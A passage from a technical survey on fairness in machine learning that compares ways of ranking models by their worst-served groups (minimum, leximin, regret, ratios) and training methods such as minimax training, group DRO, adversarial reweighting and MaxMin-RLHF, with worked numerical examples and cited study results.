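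ρ = 1 − [0 × w₁ + 1 × w₂ + … + (*m* − 1) × wₘ] / (*m* − 1).

The minimum has ρ = 1, the equal-weighted average 0.5 and the maximum 0. The mean of the lowest three of ten groups has ρ = 0.89. With two groups, ρ is the weight on the lower score. Y ranks above Z when ρ is above 8/13, or about 0.62.

Gilda and Gilda do not insist on the minimum. They want leaderboards to state how pessimistic their rule is.

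Gilda and Gilda argue for using the minimum score where one failure undermines everything else. A fluent answer that is false is still a bad answer, so a high score for fluency shouldn't compensate for a low score for factual accuracy. They treat a model's performance in English and Spanish differently, because failures in one language leave the other intact, and they don't recommend the minimum there. Their reasoning therefore doesn't support ranking models by their worst language.

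### Pareto improvements and leximin

Ranking models by their lowest group accuracy can miss an improvement that makes no group worse off. Suppose a model's accuracies on four groups are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a new version raises the last two to 85% and 95%. This is a Pareto improvement, but both versions have a minimum of 60%, so they rank equally. The mean of the two lowest scores is also unchanged, at 65%.

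Leximin fixes this by comparing the sorted scores from lowest to highest until two differ. Here both versions have a lowest score of 60% and a second-lowest of 70%, so the third-lowest decides the ranking, and the new version wins with 85% to 80%. Leximin always ranks a Pareto improvement higher, because raising any group's score raises at least one entry in the sorted list and lowers none.

Leximin keeps maximin's trade-offs and changes the ranking only when models' lowest scores tie exactly, which is uncommon when a few large groups determine the result. It also ranks models without giving each one a score, so a leaderboard that uses it has to print either each model's full sorted list of group scores or just the ranks.

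Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, tested whether eight rules for combining scores always reward a Pareto improvement and always rank the option with the better worst case higher. Only leximin passed both tests. The ordinary average and the geometric mean passed the first but failed the second. Some evaluators of search engines use the geometric mean to emphasize low scores, but it ranks scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 above three scores of 0.25. A measure based on the lowest quarter of scores failed both tests, since it ignores improvements higher up and lets a gain for the second-worst case outweigh a loss for the worst. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, also failed both. It penalizes raising one of three 0.5 scores to 0.6, although this harms no one.

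### Diaz's study of search and recommendation

Diaz also tested the rules on real results from 24 tracks of TREC and from three sets of recommendations for films, beers and books. TREC is an annual evaluation in which research teams run their search systems on the same queries. Each score was for a single query or user instead of a group, which makes the worst case much more extreme.

The minimum was nearly useless for ranking. In one TREC 2021 task, 83% of the submitted runs tied on their worst query, as measured by the quality of the top ten results. Almost every system fails completely on some query, so its minimum is zero. With average precision, another measure of search quality, 54 of the 110 runs in a 2004 track tied on the minimum, and only 2 tied under leximin. In each of the three recommendation datasets, all 21 systems tied on the minimum and none tied under leximin.

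Leximin separated the systems but ranked them quite differently from the average. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 when leximin was compared with the average. It was generally between 0.5 and 0.9 when leximin was compared with the other rules that emphasize low scores. One system fell from 6th place by the average to 36th by leximin, another fell from 16th to 44th, and a third rose from 31st to 9th.

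These jumps show that the choice of rule matters in practice, but not that leximin's order is better. When many scores are zero, leximin first ranks the system with fewer complete failures higher, which is sensible. If systems tie on that count, a tiny difference on one query can outweigh all the higher scores. Many of the tracks had only about 50 queries, so a different sample could have produced quite different ranks. Diaz acknowledges that leximin is hard to analyze with ordinary statistics and suggests a smoothed version, which compares the sums of the lowest *k* scores and, if these tie, moves the window of *k* scores up by one place. Unlike a plain mean of the lowest *k*, this version still rewards every Pareto improvement, but it no longer guarantees priority to the worst case. With *k* = 2, for example, it ranks scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0 above three scores of 0.1.

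Diaz points out that leximin and the average give the same order when every score is 0 or 1, since both then just count failures. Accuracy benchmarks score each item as right or wrong, so leximin over single test items would reproduce the ordinary leaderboard, with X ahead of Y. A ranking can give priority to the worst-off only if the items are first sorted into groups.

### Groups that are hard for every model

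When one group is difficult for all models, its score is nearly always the minimum, and the ranking does not reflect how the models perform on other groups. Gilda and Gilda found a version of this problem in HELM, a family of public leaderboards from Stanford. They re-ranked 54 models on HELM Lite by the lowest of ten test scores instead of the mean. The two rankings had no top-five models in common, and one model moved 21 places. On another HELM leaderboard, with 22 models and five tests, the two rankings shared four of their top five models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it scored 0.28 on a hard mathematics test.

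The lowest score on HELM Lite was about 0.26, for translation. HELM measures translation with BLEU, which compares the wording with a reference translation, and even good translations score far below 1. Ranking models by their minimum score therefore turned a test of ten abilities largely into a test of translation, mainly because BLEU is a harsher scale. HELM's tests are tasks, not groups of people, but the same thing could happen with groups.

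Instead of comparing raw scores, evaluators can compare each score with the best that a model could achieve for that group. If a*ᵢ is the highest achievable accuracy for group *i* and bᵢ is the accuracy of a simple baseline, such as guessing, there are two common ways to do this:

- Regret is the shortfall from the best, a*ᵢ − aᵢ. The rule picks the model whose largest regret is smallest.
- Relative improvement is the share of the possible gain that the model achieves, (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (a*ᵢ − bᵢ). The rule picks the model whose smallest share is largest.

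Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions by phone, and guessing gets 50% right. The best achievable accuracy is 96% for callers with a good line and 65% for callers with a bad line.

| | Good line | Bad line | Minimum | Largest regret | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 64% | **64%** | 26 points | 43% |
| Model Q | 88% | 57% | 57% | **8 points** | 47% |
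| Model R | 84% | 62% | 62% | 12 points | **74%** |

Each rule gives a different winner. P wins on the minimum, though it scores 26 points below the best achievable for callers with a good line. Q wins on regret because an 8-point shortfall counts equally for both groups, even though 8 points is more than half of what a model can gain on a bad line. R wins on relative improvement.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, defend this last rule by treating the groups as parties who bargain over one shared model. If they can't agree, they all get the baseline. Each would ideally have the model that is best for its own members. The rule then matches a solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. With two groups, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

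1. No other available model is better for one group and at least as good for the other.
2. Swapping the groups' names changes nothing.
3. Measuring one group's loss in different units changes nothing.
4. If more models become available and the other group's best possible result stays the same, a group never ends up worse off.

No rule can meet all four conditions when there are more than two groups, so Han and colleagues weaken the fourth and use leximin to break ties. They also show that no group does worse under the resulting rule than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. Minimizing the largest regret doesn't guarantee this.

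US census data from North Dakota illustrate the difference between minimizing the largest regret and maximizing the smallest relative improvement. The task is to predict full-time workers' incomes from their ages, and age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. The model with the smallest maximum regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were worse than if the model had ignored age. Maximizing the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. The possible improvement often differs between groups. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, it was roughly equal in only 27% of cases and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%.

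The percentages make the result for regret look worse than it is. If the largest possible gain is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, moving from the regret rule to relative improvement raises white workers' gain by 1.31 units, from −0.74 to 0.57, and lowers non-white workers' gain by 2.5 units, from 8.2 to 5.7. Relative improvement treats 57% of a small benefit as equal to 57% of a large one, which follows from the third condition. Ignoring the units makes sense when they aren't comparable, as with BLEU and accuracy. But when the scores measure the same service to different people, it discards the size of the benefit, which a follower of Rawls would want to know.

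Both rules also require the best achievable accuracy for each group, which benchmarks don't provide. An evaluator could use the best score that any existing model has reached, but then a new model can change the order of old ones. If a specialized model reached 75% on bad lines, Q's largest regret would rise to 18 points and R's only to 13, so R would overtake Q.

A more serious drawback is that the best existing score may be low because of neglect. A noisy line limits every model, but low accuracy in Yoruba may just mean that nobody has collected enough Yoruba recordings. If all models score about 60% in Yoruba, their regret there is close to zero, even though they all serve its speakers poorly. Evaluators who report regret or relative improvement should therefore also publish the raw scores.

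### Ratios of small error rates

Ratios are common in tests of face recognition, where a system checks whether two photographs show the same person. A false match occurs when the system wrongly identifies two different people as the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, public results from the US standards agency, sets each algorithm to an overall false match rate of 0.003% and lists both ratios from the table above.

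At such low rates, a ratio is a poor measure of how often people suffer from errors. Suppose one algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers in its best-served group and 10 in 100,000 in its worst-served group, while another wrongly matches 1,000 in 100,000 and 2,000 in 100,000. The ratios are 10 and 2, so the second algorithm looks fairer, although even its best-served group has 100 times the false-match rate of the first algorithm's worst-served group.

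The ratio can also rise while the gap shrinks. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested general-purpose models that accept images and FaceLLM-8B, a model trained for faces. As the threshold for declaring a match became stricter, FaceLLM-8B's largest gap in false match rates between ethnic groups fell from 2.0 points to 1.2 and then to 0.2. The worst-to-best ratio rose from 1.5 to 4.9 and then to infinity, because at least one group had almost no false matches left. Three of the four groups had 800 or fewer comparisons between their own members, so at an overall false match rate of 0.1% one would expect less than one false match in each. The infinite ratio is therefore due more to the small number of comparisons than to the model's behavior.

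Dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean makes the measure steadier, because every group affects the denominator. If three groups have a false match rate of 1% and a fourth has 0.01%, the worst-to-best ratio is 100, while the worst rate is only 3.2 times the geometric mean. But if any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and this ratio can't be calculated either. With two groups, it is the square root of the worst-to-best ratio, so it always ranks models in the same order.

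A ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. WHO's *Chapter 20. Pairwise summary measures of health inequality* gives the example of a vaccine that reaches 75% of urban children and 15% of rural children. Urban children are 5.0 times as likely to have the vaccine, and rural children are 3.4 times as likely to lack it, while the difference is 60 points either way. For X and Z, the choice changes which model looks fairer. Z's lowest accuracy is 81% of its highest, compared with 63% for X, so Z looks fairer by accuracy. But Z's highest error rate is 20 times its lowest, compared with 8 times for X, so X looks fairer by errors.

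Like parity, ratios can reward a model that is bad for everyone. On a second set of faces, Ovis1.5 had an error rate of about 49%, hardly better than guessing, while FaceLLM-8B had the lowest, about 29%, and was more accurate for each of the four ethnic groups. Yet Ovis1.5 ranks higher by the worst-to-best ratio of false matches, at 1.10 against 4.76. Ranking by the minimum may overlook a Pareto improvement, but it never ranks a model below one that is worse for every group.

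Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, therefore recommend looking at overall errors and inequality together and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. This reduced 126 algorithms to 9. Among the 9, the one with the fewest missed matches (0.22%) was also the least equal, and a more equal one missed 0.38%, so a buyer still had to decide how many more missed matches to accept for greater equality. Applied directly to group accuracies, the same procedure discards X, which Z beats for both groups, but does not decide between Y and Z.

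## Training a model for its worst-off group

A developer who wants a higher worst-group score can change what training minimizes. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce its loss. Suppose the data contain *m* groups. Let L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) be the groups' average losses when the parameters are θ, and let p₁, …, pₘ be their shares of the training data. The two objectives are:

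- Average-loss training: minimize p₁L₁(θ) + … + pₘLₘ(θ).
- Minimax training: minimize the largest of L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ).

A hypothetical model with a single parameter, θ, shows the difference. Group A supplies 90% of the data and has a loss of θ². Group B supplies 10% and has a loss of (1 − θ)². The best setting is therefore 0 for A and 1 for B.

| | Average-loss training | Minimax training |
|---|---|---|
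| Chosen θ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss of group A | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Loss of group B | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Average-loss training gives almost no weight to group B. Minimax training sets θ at the midpoint, because moving it in either direction would raise one group's loss above 0.25.

Both objectives use loss because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so it can't guide the smaller improvements in between. But the group with the highest loss isn't always the one with the lowest accuracy. A common loss for classification is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every item from group C. It gets them all right, with an average loss of 0.51. On group D, it gives the right answer a probability of 99% on four items out of five and 20% on the fifth,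 which it gets wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, but its average loss is 0.33. Minimax training would try to reduce group C's loss, although D has the lower accuracy.

### A learner against an adversary

Researchers usually treat minimax training as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and an adversary, who chooses nonnegative group weights q₁, …, qₘ that add up to 1. The learner tries to minimize the weighted loss q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ), and the adversary tries to maximize it. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, which makes the weighted loss equal to that group's loss. The learner therefore has to minimize the largest group loss, which is the minimax problem.

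In practice the adversary has to shift weight between groups gradually. If it put all its weight on group B in the example, the learner would choose θ = 1, which gives group A a loss of 1. The adversary would then switch entirely to A, the learner would choose θ = 0, and the two would alternate forever.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the game that avoids this. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data. In each round, the learner trains a model that minimizes the weighted loss, and the adversary multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η is a step size. With a step size of 1 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the first four rounds of the example go as follows.

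| Round | Weight on B | Chosen θ | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The weights approach one half each, and θ approaches the minimax setting. The method outputs a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. If losses lie between 0 and 1, ln(*m*)/(2ε²) rounds bring the largest group loss within ε of the lowest possible value. For ten groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 11,500 rounds, each requiring a complete training run. This is feasible for a linear regression but not for a large neural network.

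*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes Rawls's original position as the same kind of game, where the adversary is the enemy who assigns people their places in society. Cousins shows that weaker adversaries lead to milder principles than maximin, and that the weakest leads to optimizing the average. If the adversary in the example can put a weight of at most 0.3 on group B, the learner chooses θ = 0.3, and the losses are 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B.

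### Group distributionally robust optimization

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted the game to neural networks. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, updates the weights during a single training run. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. The method repeats four steps:

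1. Draw a small batch of examples and calculate the loss for each group in it.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss).
3. Divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. Step 2 gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.23. Dividing each by their sum, 1.84, gives new weights of about 0.33 and 0.67, so errors on the second group now count twice as much as errors on the first. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.20 and 0.80. With a step size of 0.01, the first update would only reach 0.498 and 0.502, so a few unusually high losses in one group would hardly affect training.

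For the same number of passes through the data, the method's training time is within 5% of standard training's. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, which roughly means that the loss has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the support for using the method on them is experimental.

A simpler option is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. This corrects for group size but not for difficulty, and a large group may be harder than a small one. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling gave lower worst-group accuracy than standard training.

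Sometimes no fixed group weights will lead training to select the model with the smallest worst-group loss. Suppose only three models are available, and their losses for two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the smallest worst-group loss, and its weighted loss is 0.6 whatever the weights are. But one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this form. The random mixtures of Diana and colleagues would avoid the problem. Choosing between the first two models by coin toss gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than 0.6, although a user could still get the model that has a loss of 1 for their group.

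### Why large networks also need regularization

A large network can memorize its training set. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups' losses has almost no effect. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group, because it memorized that group's few training examples without learning a rule that also works for new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network had to recognize hair color. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. With ordinary settings, both methods classified nearly every training photograph correctly, but both had only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set.

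The remedy is regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form adds a penalty for large parameters, λ × (the sum of their squares). Another, early stopping, ends training before the network has memorized all the data. When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ to a thousand times its usual value on CelebA, neither standard training nor group DRO could fit every photograph, so the objective determined which errors remained. Worst-group accuracy on the training photographs was 40.4% with standard training and 93.4% with group DRO. On the test photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%.

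Small groups can still lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. In the Waterbirds data, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Even with a strong penalty, its accuracy fell by 15.4 points on new images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 2, the addition is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so the small group has more weight in training than its loss alone would give it. C = 2 worked best on Waterbirds. With C = 4, accuracy rose for the small groups but fell for the large ones.

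### Avoiding needless harm

Minimax training can lose accuracy unnecessarily for the same reason that ranking by the minimum can miss a Pareto improvement. Suppose no model can reduce group C's loss below 0.30. A model with losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 for groups A, B and C then ties with one whose losses are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30, because both have a worst-group loss of 0.30. The adversary may put nearly all its weight on C, in which case training does little to reduce the losses for A and B.

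Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, consider only Pareto-optimal models, in which no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's. From these they choose the one with the smallest maximum group loss. To find Pareto-optimal models, they minimize a weighted sum of the group losses in which every weight is positive. The result is Pareto-optimal because any model that was better for some group and worse for none would have a lower weighted sum.

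Their algorithm, APStar, searches for the right weights:

1. Train a model with the current weights and calculate every group's loss.
2. Compare these losses with the smallest maximum found so far.
3. Shift weight toward the groups whose losses are at or above that value, and train again.
4. Make the shifts smaller as the search goes on, and return the best model found.

If three groups start with equal weights and one is above the target, a first shift of one half raises that group's weight to 2/3 and lowers the others to 1/6 each. Each of these steps requires training a model, so APStar takes more computation than group DRO, which needs only a single run.

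*OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, implements a related rule that selects, from the models with the highest possible minimum group accuracy, the one with the highest overall accuracy. This tie-break guarantees Pareto optimality, because raising one group's accuracy without lowering another's would also raise overall accuracy.

Martinez and colleagues also prove that a model with equal losses for all groups is never better for any group than their minimax model. If a policy requires equality, a developer can start from the minimax model and add errors for the better-served groups. Diana and colleagues found that training for equal error rates hurt every group in COMPAS, a set of arrest records used to predict reoffending. Group error rates were between about 29.5% and 32.5% under their minimax model, but rose to 38–39% when the model was trained to equalize them.

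A model with equal losses across groups is sometimes also minimax. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) builds a training method on this connection. In the simplest case, a model has the same loss for every group, and no other model is better for all groups at once. Any model with a smaller maximum loss would be better for every group, so none exists, and the equal-loss model is minimax. Such a model doesn't always exist, because some groups may be harder to predict whatever the developer does.

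Pareto optimality doesn't limit how much the other groups may lose, as long as some group gains. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, using groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Worst-group accuracy rose from 19.0% to 72.6%, but accuracy over all patients fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. That drop doesn't count as needless harm by their definition, though someone who weighs every patient equally might well object.

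### Capping the worst loss

Diana and colleagues offer a compromise. The developer sets a cap γ on every group's loss and minimizes the average loss subject to that cap. This is the training counterpart of the minimum standards that some critics of leveling down prefer. In the one-parameter example, the results are:

| Cap on each group's loss | Chosen θ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
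| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Lowering the cap from 0.81 to 0.64 reduces group B's loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by only 0.01. The last step reduces B's loss by 0.11 but raises the average by 0.07. The first improvements raise the average so little because it hardly changes near its own minimum. Even a developer who cares mainly about the average therefore has a good reason to lower the cap somewhat, but not necessarily all the way.

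Diana and colleagues find the model for a given cap by having the adversary add weight to any group whose loss is above the cap and remove added weight from any group whose loss is below it. They repeat this for a range of caps to trace the whole curve.

The cap is necessary when the goal is to minimize the worst group's false positive rate. A model that predicts that nobody will reoffend has no false positives in any group, so it is an optimal minimax solution even though it is useless. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Reducing that rate to zero raised the overall error to 44%, while capping it at 5% kept the overall error at 39%.

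### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues earlier brought Rawls into this line of research in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute and draw on his claim that the difference principle is stable because the worst-off have reason to support it. Like Jørgensen and Søgaard, they worry that badly served users will leave and disappear from the data. If the developer keeps retraining the product on current users' data, the product then gets worse for the group's remaining members.

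In their model, the number of users in group *k* changes from one round to the next as follows:

next users = current users × ν(Lₖ) + bₖ,

where ν(Lₖ) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new users. Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups arrive every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. With error rates of 10% and 40%, the groups level off at 10,000 and 2,500 users, so the second supplies only 20% of the data. If retraining on those data changes the error rates to 5% and 60%, the groups move toward 20,000 and about 1,670 users, and the second group's share falls to 8%.

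The loop can start even when the groups are equal. In one of their examples, a model guesses a single number. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. With equal groups, average-loss training guesses 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). If one group slips to 49% of users, the guess moves toward the other group, and the smaller group falls to about 48.9% in the next round. The equal split is unstable, so chance alone can eventually leave one group badly served.

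Keeping the worst group's loss low enough prevents a group from shrinking as its users leave. Suppose 30% of new users come from one group, no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round, and the share of a group's users who leave each round equals its error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues' result implies that if this group starts with over 20% of all users, it will stay above 20% as long as its error rate never exceeds 15%. They admit that developers can rarely check such a condition. The argument also applies only where people are free to leave, and claimants of government benefits are not.

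### Finding the badly served without group labels

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit α on the smallest group's share. They consider every reweighting of the training data within a certain distance of the original and minimize the loss under the worst one. The distance is large enough to include the reweighting that leaves only a group of size α. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of any group that large, whoever its members are. It equals the lowest value, over all η, of

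C × √(the mean of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²) + η, with C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, and η is now a threshold. In practice, the developer can pick η and minimize the mean of the squared excesses. With η = 0.5, losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 contribute 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.36. Training ignores everyone below the threshold and concentrates on the largest losses.

In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users, average-loss training became unstable, and in most runs accuracy for the shrinking group dropped sharply after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

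They also ran an experiment in which 1,000 paid online workers used an autocomplete program to retype ten tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. The researchers had trained ten versions of the program, one for each combination of the two methods and five mixtures of the dialects. Each worker rated the program from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slight declines for Standard American English.

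The experiment supports the link between the training method and satisfaction better than it supports the feedback loop. No users quit over successive rounds, and the workers retyped tweets in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own.

The examples with the highest losses may be outliers rather than members of a disadvantaged group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

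Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid chasing outliers by restricting the adversary. Their adversary is a second model that sees each example's features and correct label and gives it a score *f* between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

1 + *n* × *f* / (the sum of all the scores),

where *n* is the number of examples. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give weights of 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The adversary trains to raise the weighted loss while the main model trains to lower it. In the experiments the adversary was a simple linear model, which can't pick out scattered individuals. It can raise the weight of a whole region of the data, such as high earners with certain kinds of jobs, if the main model makes many mistakes there.

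Lahoti's method works only if the badly served group differs from others in the data besides group membership. In census data on income, a linear model could predict race from the other information with 90% accuracy, and the method improved results for the worst group. On COMPAS, the accuracy was only 61%, and the method brought no improvement for the worst group. Lahoti's and Hashimoto's methods both got worse when labels were deliberately flipped. Hashimoto's, set to protect groups of at least 20%, deteriorated sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong, while Lahoti's held up better.

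### Training under a privacy guarantee

A developer who has group labels may also need to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record makes any given result of training at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The standard method limits how much each example can change the model (clipping) and then adds random noise.

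Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, explain why clipping, which limits each example's influence, conflicts with minimax training. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and the adversary gives it a weight of 0.5. Each of its examples should then count 50 times as much as under average-loss training. But if the limit is 1, clipping can cut an example's contribution from 50 to 1 and undo the reweighting.

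Their method instead changes how often examples appear. In a batch of 500, a group with a weight of 0.4 gets 200 places. If the group has 1,000 people, each batch includes a fifth of them. Using a person's data more often reveals more about them, so the method sets a stricter clipping limit for groups that it samples more heavily, which gives everyone the same privacy protection. The updates to the group weights also need noise, because they depend on people's losses.

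Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compared the method with five others on three datasets, and it had the highest worst-group accuracy at ε = 1. On celebrity photographs it reached 64.4%, compared with 16.7% for standard private training. The privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label but not their group membership, which may be what they want to hide. Privacy also limits how much a very small group can influence the model, however heavily the group is weighted.

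### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. A single reward model combines all the raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer answer 1 one time in ten, then raters overall choose answer 1 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score answer 1 higher, even though the minority usually prefers answer 2.

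Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the maximin rule to this problem:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate the language model's average reward under every reward model.
4. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Then return to step 3.

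The groups here consist of people with similar preferences, so the method needs no demographic labels, only a record of who made each choice.

In one experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case, because a single review can satisfy both groups. When two groups want opposite answers, maximin can only produce a compromise.

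A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than random guessing. With equal numbers from both groups, ordinary RLHF beat the original model in 56% of comparisons by one group's standards and 52% by the other's, while the maximin version reached 57.5% and 60%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so some of the difference may be due to chance. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences after training, says the maximin method has notable practical limitations.

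Comparing rewards between groups is a more basic difficulty. The reward models predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of the predictions. But it can change which group has the lowest reward. Suppose answer 1 has rewards of 1.0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, and answer 2 has rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. Maximin selects answer 2, whose lower reward is 0.4. If the second group's rewards all go up by 1, answer 1 has rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, and answer 2 has 0.4 and 1.6. Maximin now selects answer 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. To identify the worst-off group, a developer first has to put the rewards on a common scale, which people's choices between answers don't provide.

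## How far training raises worst-group accuracy

Papers that introduce a training method often report a large gain in worst-group accuracy over average-loss training. Broader comparisons have found smaller gains, and on many datasets none. Training for the worst-off group helps most when a model can rely on a shortcut that fails for a small group, or when one of the possible answers is rare. It helps little when the groups are demographic and the data already contain the information the model needs for each one. Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots.

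### Shortcuts and rare answers

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven training methods on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held back from training for this purpose). One very simple method discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains in the standard way.

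| Worst-group accuracy | Celebrity photographs | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 7 points over standard training, and discarding data raised it by 5.3. On Waterbirds, discarding left only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it gave the highest score. The exception was the sentence pairs, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. A model can take a shortcut there by treating words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, but few of the sentences contain them. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that discarding most of the data to remove such a mild shortcut loses about as much accuracy as it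 gains.

Careful tuning also greatly improved the results of standard training. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on the celebrity photographs, group DRO beat standard training with ordinary settings by about 46 points. Here the lead was only 7 points, although group DRO's score was almost the same.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. They sorted the datasets by how the training data differed from the test data. They also split each network into a feature extractor, which turns an image or text into a list of useful properties, and a classifier, which turns those properties into an answer. Then they trained one part or the other on balanced data.

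| Main problem in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy from balancing the classifier | From balancing the feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| A rare answer | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| A rare attribute | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| An attribute missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helped a great deal with the first two problems, but neither approach helped when the training data lacked an attribute altogether, because reweighting the existing examples adds no information about the missing ones.

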